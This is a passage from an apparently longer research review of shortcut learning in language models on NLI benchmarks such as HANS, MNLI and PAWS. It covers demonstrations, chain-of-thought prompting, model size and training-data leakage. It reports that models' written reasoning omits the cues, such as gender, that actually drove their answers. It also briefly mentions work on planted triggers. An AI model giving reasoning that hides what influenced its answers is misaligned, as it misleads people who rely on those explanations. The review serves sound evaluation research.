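With demonstrations, ChatGLM3 got every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong on all three parts of HANS. It scored 35.6% on MNLI, close to the 33% that a model would get by always answering "entailment". A preference for that label is enough to explain the 100-point gap between its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

A general preference for answering "entailment" would not fully explain LLaMA2-70B's errors on HANS. The model scored 57.8% on MNLI, so even if all its errors were false "entailment" answers, it mislabeled at most 63% of the non-entailed pairs there. On HANS, it mislabeled 97% of the non-entailed pairs. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives a limit of 57%. On HANS, it mislabeled 91% of the non-entailed constituent pairs, well above the limit, but only 61% of the lexical-overlap ones, which a label preference could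 almost explain.

Label preference also distorts the zero-shot figures. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B answered "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs, and HANS counts "neutral" as "non-entailment". This lowers the measured gap and probably explains why Mistral's is negative. Some of the increase in GPT-3.5's gap may therefore come from demonstrations correcting its preference for "neutral". Its constituent gap was 42 points larger than its lexical-overlap gap without demonstrations and 33 points larger with them, so the demonstrations mostly made it answer "entailment" more often on all HANS pairs.

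Demonstrations can strengthen a model's preference for the more common answer in quite different tasks. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash infer students' learning styles from their conversations with a chatbot. The reference labels came from a questionnaire, which classified 114 of the 153 students as "sensing" and 39 as "intuitive".

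Without demonstrations, GPT-4o identified 11 of the 39 intuitive students. With 60 demonstrations, it identified none, yet its accuracy rose from 70% to 73% because it labeled more sensing students correctly. Always answering "sensing" would have scored 74.5%.

Demonstrations had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Gemini when the models had to separate "sequential" from "global" learners. With demonstrations, GPT-4o found 4 of 55 global learners, down from 13, while Gemini found 12, up from 6. The demonstrations partly reflected how common each label was, so the models could have picked up those frequencies. Short conversations may also contain little evidence of learning style, which would leave a model with few other cues.

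### Demonstrations from MNLI and from HANS

Three random MNLI examples represent the task poorly. Only 22% of such draws contain all three labels, and most lack a non-entailed pair with complete word overlap, because such pairs are rare in MNLI.

Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-3.5 test with demonstrations from the same dataset as the test item. The table gives accuracy on each half of each part of HANS.

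| HANS pairs | Zero-shot | MNLI demonstrations | HANS demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 69.5 | 93.3 | 86.3 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 58.6 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Constituent, entailed | 67.5 | 96.7 | 82.3 |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |

Replacing MNLI demonstrations with HANS ones raised accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 38.7% to 90.3%. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the results with matching demonstrations as "still worse than zero-shot" and conclude that shortcuts from pretraining outweigh the benefit of demonstrations.

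Their figures support that description only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, where matching demonstrations scored 2.0 and 5.2 points below zero-shot. Averaged over entailed and non-entailed pairs, matching demonstrations beat zero-shot on every part of HANS, by 5 to 12 points. They also beat zero-shot on all three altered versions of MNLI.

The results are less favourable when measured by the subset gap. On constituent pairs, the gap was 47.3 points with matching demonstrations and 27.3 without any, although the second figure looks better than it should because GPT-3.5 tends to answer "neutral" in the zero-shot setting.

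Weber and colleagues found no detectable effect from the source of the demonstrations, but they balanced the labels, which ruled out any effect from a chance imbalance. GPT-3.5 was given only three random examples, so its answers may have depended partly on their labels.

Demonstrations also had very uneven effects in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on arguments whose conclusions don't follow. On one type of argument, demonstrations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 95% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 88%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 4%. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores are identical with and without demonstrations in every column, possibly because of a copying error. All these arguments have the same right answer, so part of the improvement could come from a general shift towards rejecting conclusions.

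### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Yuan and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. In GPT-4's constituent results, for example, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% and barely changed accuracy on entailed pairs.

LLaMA2-13B's constituent gap shrank much more, from 95.1 points to 12.2, but its accuracy averaged over the two halves fell slightly, from 48.4% to 47.8%. It accepted fewer wrong hypotheses but also rejected more correct ones, so the smaller gap doesn't reflect better understanding of the sentences.

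Reasoning widened the gap for some models. GPT-3.5's constituent gap grew from 27.3 to 43.4 points. GPT-4's subsequence gap grew from 22.3 to 36.7 points because its accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Reasoning also didn't undo the harm from demonstrations. With three worked examples, GPT-3.5 still had a constituent gap of 68.0 points and got only 22.0% of the non-entailed pairs right. Six of the eight models, though not LLaMA2-70B, had a larger constituent gap with worked examples than with only an instruction to reason.

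A model can also use the shortcut in its written reasoning, where the steps look orderly but the decisive one only matches words. Gemini Pro accepted that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" implies "The professor recommended the bankers", and explained that the two statements were "syntactically identical". In another example, a model inferred "The judge knew the lawyer" from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor".

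Yuan and colleagues used a separate NLI model to look for contradictions in the reasoning, and it flagged more than half of the answers from most models. That figure is only as reliable as the NLI model, which may use shortcuts of its own.

### The claim about larger models

Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. Tang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about planted triggers. The table shows the subset gaps for the LLaMA2 models, averaged over the three parts of HANS.

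| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 32.8 | 81.9 | 25.6 |
| Few-shot | 2.6 | 68.1 | 97.0 |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 25.0 | −2.3 | 25.4 |
| Few-shot, step by step | 32.7 | 25.4 | 22.2 |

The gap grows steadily with model size only for the plain few-shot prompt, but the 7B model scored 40.2% on MNLI with that prompt, so its small gap may reflect poor performance on the task. For the zero-shot prompt, the largest model has the smallest gap, and the 13B model stands out for its strong bias toward "entailment".

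Results from the newer LLaMA3 models support the claim better. With the zero-shot prompt, the constituent gap was 38.9 points for the 8B model and 72.8 for the 70B model, and the subsequence gaps were 40.0 and 59.8. The larger model did worse on the pairs that contradict the shortcut even though it was 12 points more accurate on MNLI, the ordinary task.

With step-by-step reasoning, LLaMA3-70B's constituent gap became −23.1 points because it rejected more than half of the entailed pairs. GPT-4 was more accurate on MNLI than any of the LLaMA models and had much smaller gaps than LLaMA2-70B with demonstrations. More capable models therefore don't necessarily rely more on shortcuts, and two model families are too few to establish a trend with size.

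### Demonstrations with explanations

Explanations in the demonstrations might steer a model away from surface patterns. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) compared three versions of a prompt with eight demonstrations. The demonstrations gave only labels, explained the right label, or explained every possible label. In the last version, the model also had to argue for each label on the test item and then choose the one with the most valid reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the demonstrations.

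The demonstrations came from SNLI for the HANS test and from QQP for the PAWS test. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over four random draws.

| Model | HANS, labels only | HANS, right label explained | HANS, all labels explained | PAWS, labels only | PAWS, right label explained | PAWS, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
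| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

Explaining all the labels helped Gemini 2.0 Flash most, raising its HANS score by 12 points. GPT-4o gained less than 1 point, which is smaller than the variation between draws. On PAWS, explaining only the right label slightly lowered every model's score, while explaining both labels raised it for four of the five models.

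As PAWS scores improved, accuracy on the ordinary questions in QQP fell from 81.1% to 70.8% for Phi-4 and from 83.7% to 78.9% for GPT-4o. Phi-4's transfer gap went from 11.7 points to −5.2, but more of that change came from the loss on QQP than from the gain on PAWS. A general shift towards answering "not a paraphrase" could produce this pattern.

Much of the gain may not require written explanations. In a further test on ANLI, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with labels only, 68.2% with the right label explained and 70.9% with all labels explained. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the labels-only prompt raised the average to 68.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model reason at all, and about 2 points came from explaining all the labels.

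### Models trained to reason

Some newer models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that such models had smaller accuracy gaps than other models. The result is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

The test used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the same cue pointing to the wrong answer. The cues included a written hint, asterisks around an option and a thicker box around one of the objects. Because both versions contain the same question, its difficulty cannot explain the gap in accuracy between them.

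Models trained with reinforcement learning, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had smaller gaps and mentioned the cue more often in their reasoning. Models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples did no better than models without reasoning training. The models also differ in size and developer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It also includes only combinations of model and cue with a statistically significant gap.

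When all 25 demonstrations followed the cue, the gap grew in the models trained with reinforcement learning, but not detectably in the others. Many models also had large gaps with no demonstrations or with unbiased ones, so biased demonstrations were not the only cause.

Balasubramanian and colleagues then tested language models on text alone, with cues such as always placing the correct answer first. Models with and without reasoning training were about equally susceptible to these cues. The advantage of reasoning training found with images therefore may not carry over to text-only tests such as HANS.

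The written reasoning also left out some of what influenced the answer. It often cited the background when the models classified birds, but it never cited gender as a basis for the answer when they judged hair colour, although their accuracy depended on gender. Some models reasoned correctly towards one option and then abruptly chose the other, which may help to reveal a cue that the reasoning omits.

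### Altered items and hidden flips

The altered MNLI pairs in Shortcut Suite have the same labels and nearly the same content as the originals, which avoids one weakness of comparing MNLI with HANS. The negation version adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. The position version adds a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of one of the sentences. The style version rewrites the premises in the language of the Bible. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

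| Prompt | Original MNLI | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Few-shot | 83.9 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 81.3 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Few-shot, step by step | 83.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

The negation phrases had the largest effect, lowering GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy by 31.3 points. GPT-4 also predicted "contradiction" more often, as expected if it associates negation words with that label. Combining demonstrations with reasoning halved the loss. Unlike on HANS, worked examples helped more than the instruction to reason did on its own.

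The alterations themselves may cause some of the loss. One of the six negation phrases is "and history never change", which isn't true by definition, so adding it to an entailed hypothesis arguably changes the right answer. The automatic tool that rewrote the premises may also have altered their meaning.

A small fall in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before ordinary test questions. They ran each question 20 times with the pseudo-words and 20 times without, then computed two measures:

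Instability = average size of the change in accuracy per question, ignoring direction

Worst-tail degradation = average fall in accuracy on the worst-affected 10% of questions

They subtracted an estimate of the change that random variation between runs would produce. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
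|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by an average of 15.9 points, offset by gains on others. The affected questions differed by model, and the changes were uncorrelated on average between pairs of models. These models were tested without reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the instability somewhat.

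These flips aren't shortcut use, because pseudo-words don't predict any answer. But they show that a transfer gap near zero is weak evidence that an alteration had no effect. If an alteration makes 40 of a model's 500 answers wrong and corrects 40 others, the gap is zero although 80 results have changed. The flips also provide a control for tests such as the position version of MNLI, because added text may change some answers even if it contains no cue.

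Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their paired questions with McNemar's test. If *a* is the number of questions that a model gets right only when the cue helps, and *b* is the number it gets right only when the cue misleads, the test statistic is:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

The statistic is zero whenever *a* equals *b*, however large both are, so it detects only the net effect. Reporting *a* and *b* separately would also show the flips.

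### HANS and PAWS scores of newer models

Honda and Oka report only overall accuracy on HANS, but this still limits the possible accuracy gap between entailment and non-entailment examples. On a balanced sample, GPT-4o's best score of 88.9% allows a gap of at most 22 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's 73.1% with plain demonstrations allows up to 54. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 57.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without demonstrations. Training to reason evidently didn't make this small model good at HANS, but its score is too close to chance to show whether it relies on overlap.

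PAWS is further from saturation. GPT-4o scored 65.2% with plain demonstrations, below the 73.7% that Si and colleagues reported for the older code-davinci-002. Differences in the prompt and test sample may explain the gap. In Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot tests, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% and GPT-4 scored 64.2%. All five smaller open models scored between 49.5% and 52.0%, about what a model would get on a balanced sample by giving every pair the same answer.

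On other tests, the best recent models score so high that any subset gap must be small. Six of the 14 models in Poddar and colleagues' study got more than 95% of the syllogisms right, which limits their gaps to about 10 points.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models on 148 new NLI pairs written to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Every model scored at least 93%, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 96.6% and Grok 4.7 at 93.9%, so the models can draw ordinary inferences without these cues. But the pairs were not designed to contradict the overlap shortcut, and they probably included few of the constructions that make HANS difficult.

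### Leakage, and what a near-zero gap on HANS would show

A recent model's training data may include HANS and PAWS, and Feng and colleagues' results show how much this can change a HANS score. They trained models on 15,388 examples drawn partly from HANS and MNLI, each contrasting sound reasoning with reasoning that follows a shortcut. Combined with another training method, this raised the 7B DeepSeek model's HANS score from 57.1% to 93.7%. A 14B model reached 99.6%.

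Feng and colleagues take the 99.6% as evidence that their method broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. But the model may have just learned HANS's 30 templates, and the same may be true of BERT, which scored nearly perfectly after similar training. Exposure to the templates doesn't always lead to a high score, since the 14B model scored 51.2% after training with DPO, a common method.

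To check for MNLI leakage, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for exact matches. They found 21% of MNLI premises, but only 1–4% of long hypotheses from MNLI or ANLI. Pairs whose premises appeared in the data were no more robust to removing or shuffling words than other pairs. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions.

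They also created 168 new pairs in MNLI's style, which none of the models could have seen. Without nouns, the eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on these pairs and 37–57% on the new pairs without cues. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes cue words such as "not", all seven models tested did better on the pairs without cues. Memorization can't explain this pattern on new text, so the pattern points to cues in MNLI's style of writing. However, two language models wrote the hypotheses, and most pairs had only one human checker.

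These methods would be hard to apply to HANS. The exact-match search used sequences of at least 13 words, because short sentences turn up in large collections by chance, and the average HANS sentence is too short for this. Another test checked whether models could restore a hidden word, and they often did so by copying it from the other sentence in the pair. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so correct guesses would be weak evidence of memorization.

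In Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot test, GPT-4 got 100% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right but only 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. If it had memorised all of HANS, it should have done well on both, so the gap is some evidence that it had not. It could still have learned about the best-known examples, such as the subject-object swaps that many papers quote.

A near-zero gap on HANS, with high accuracy on both halves, would show that a model can handle these 30 templates, but not whether it learned the grammar or the templates, or whether it avoids the overlap shortcut in other sentences. A large gap is easier to interpret, because having seen the correct answers should make the gap smaller. A model that does equally well on new pairs with different templates and vocabulary probably understands the constructions, while one that has a large gap only on the new pairs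 probably did well on HANS because of earlier exposure to it.
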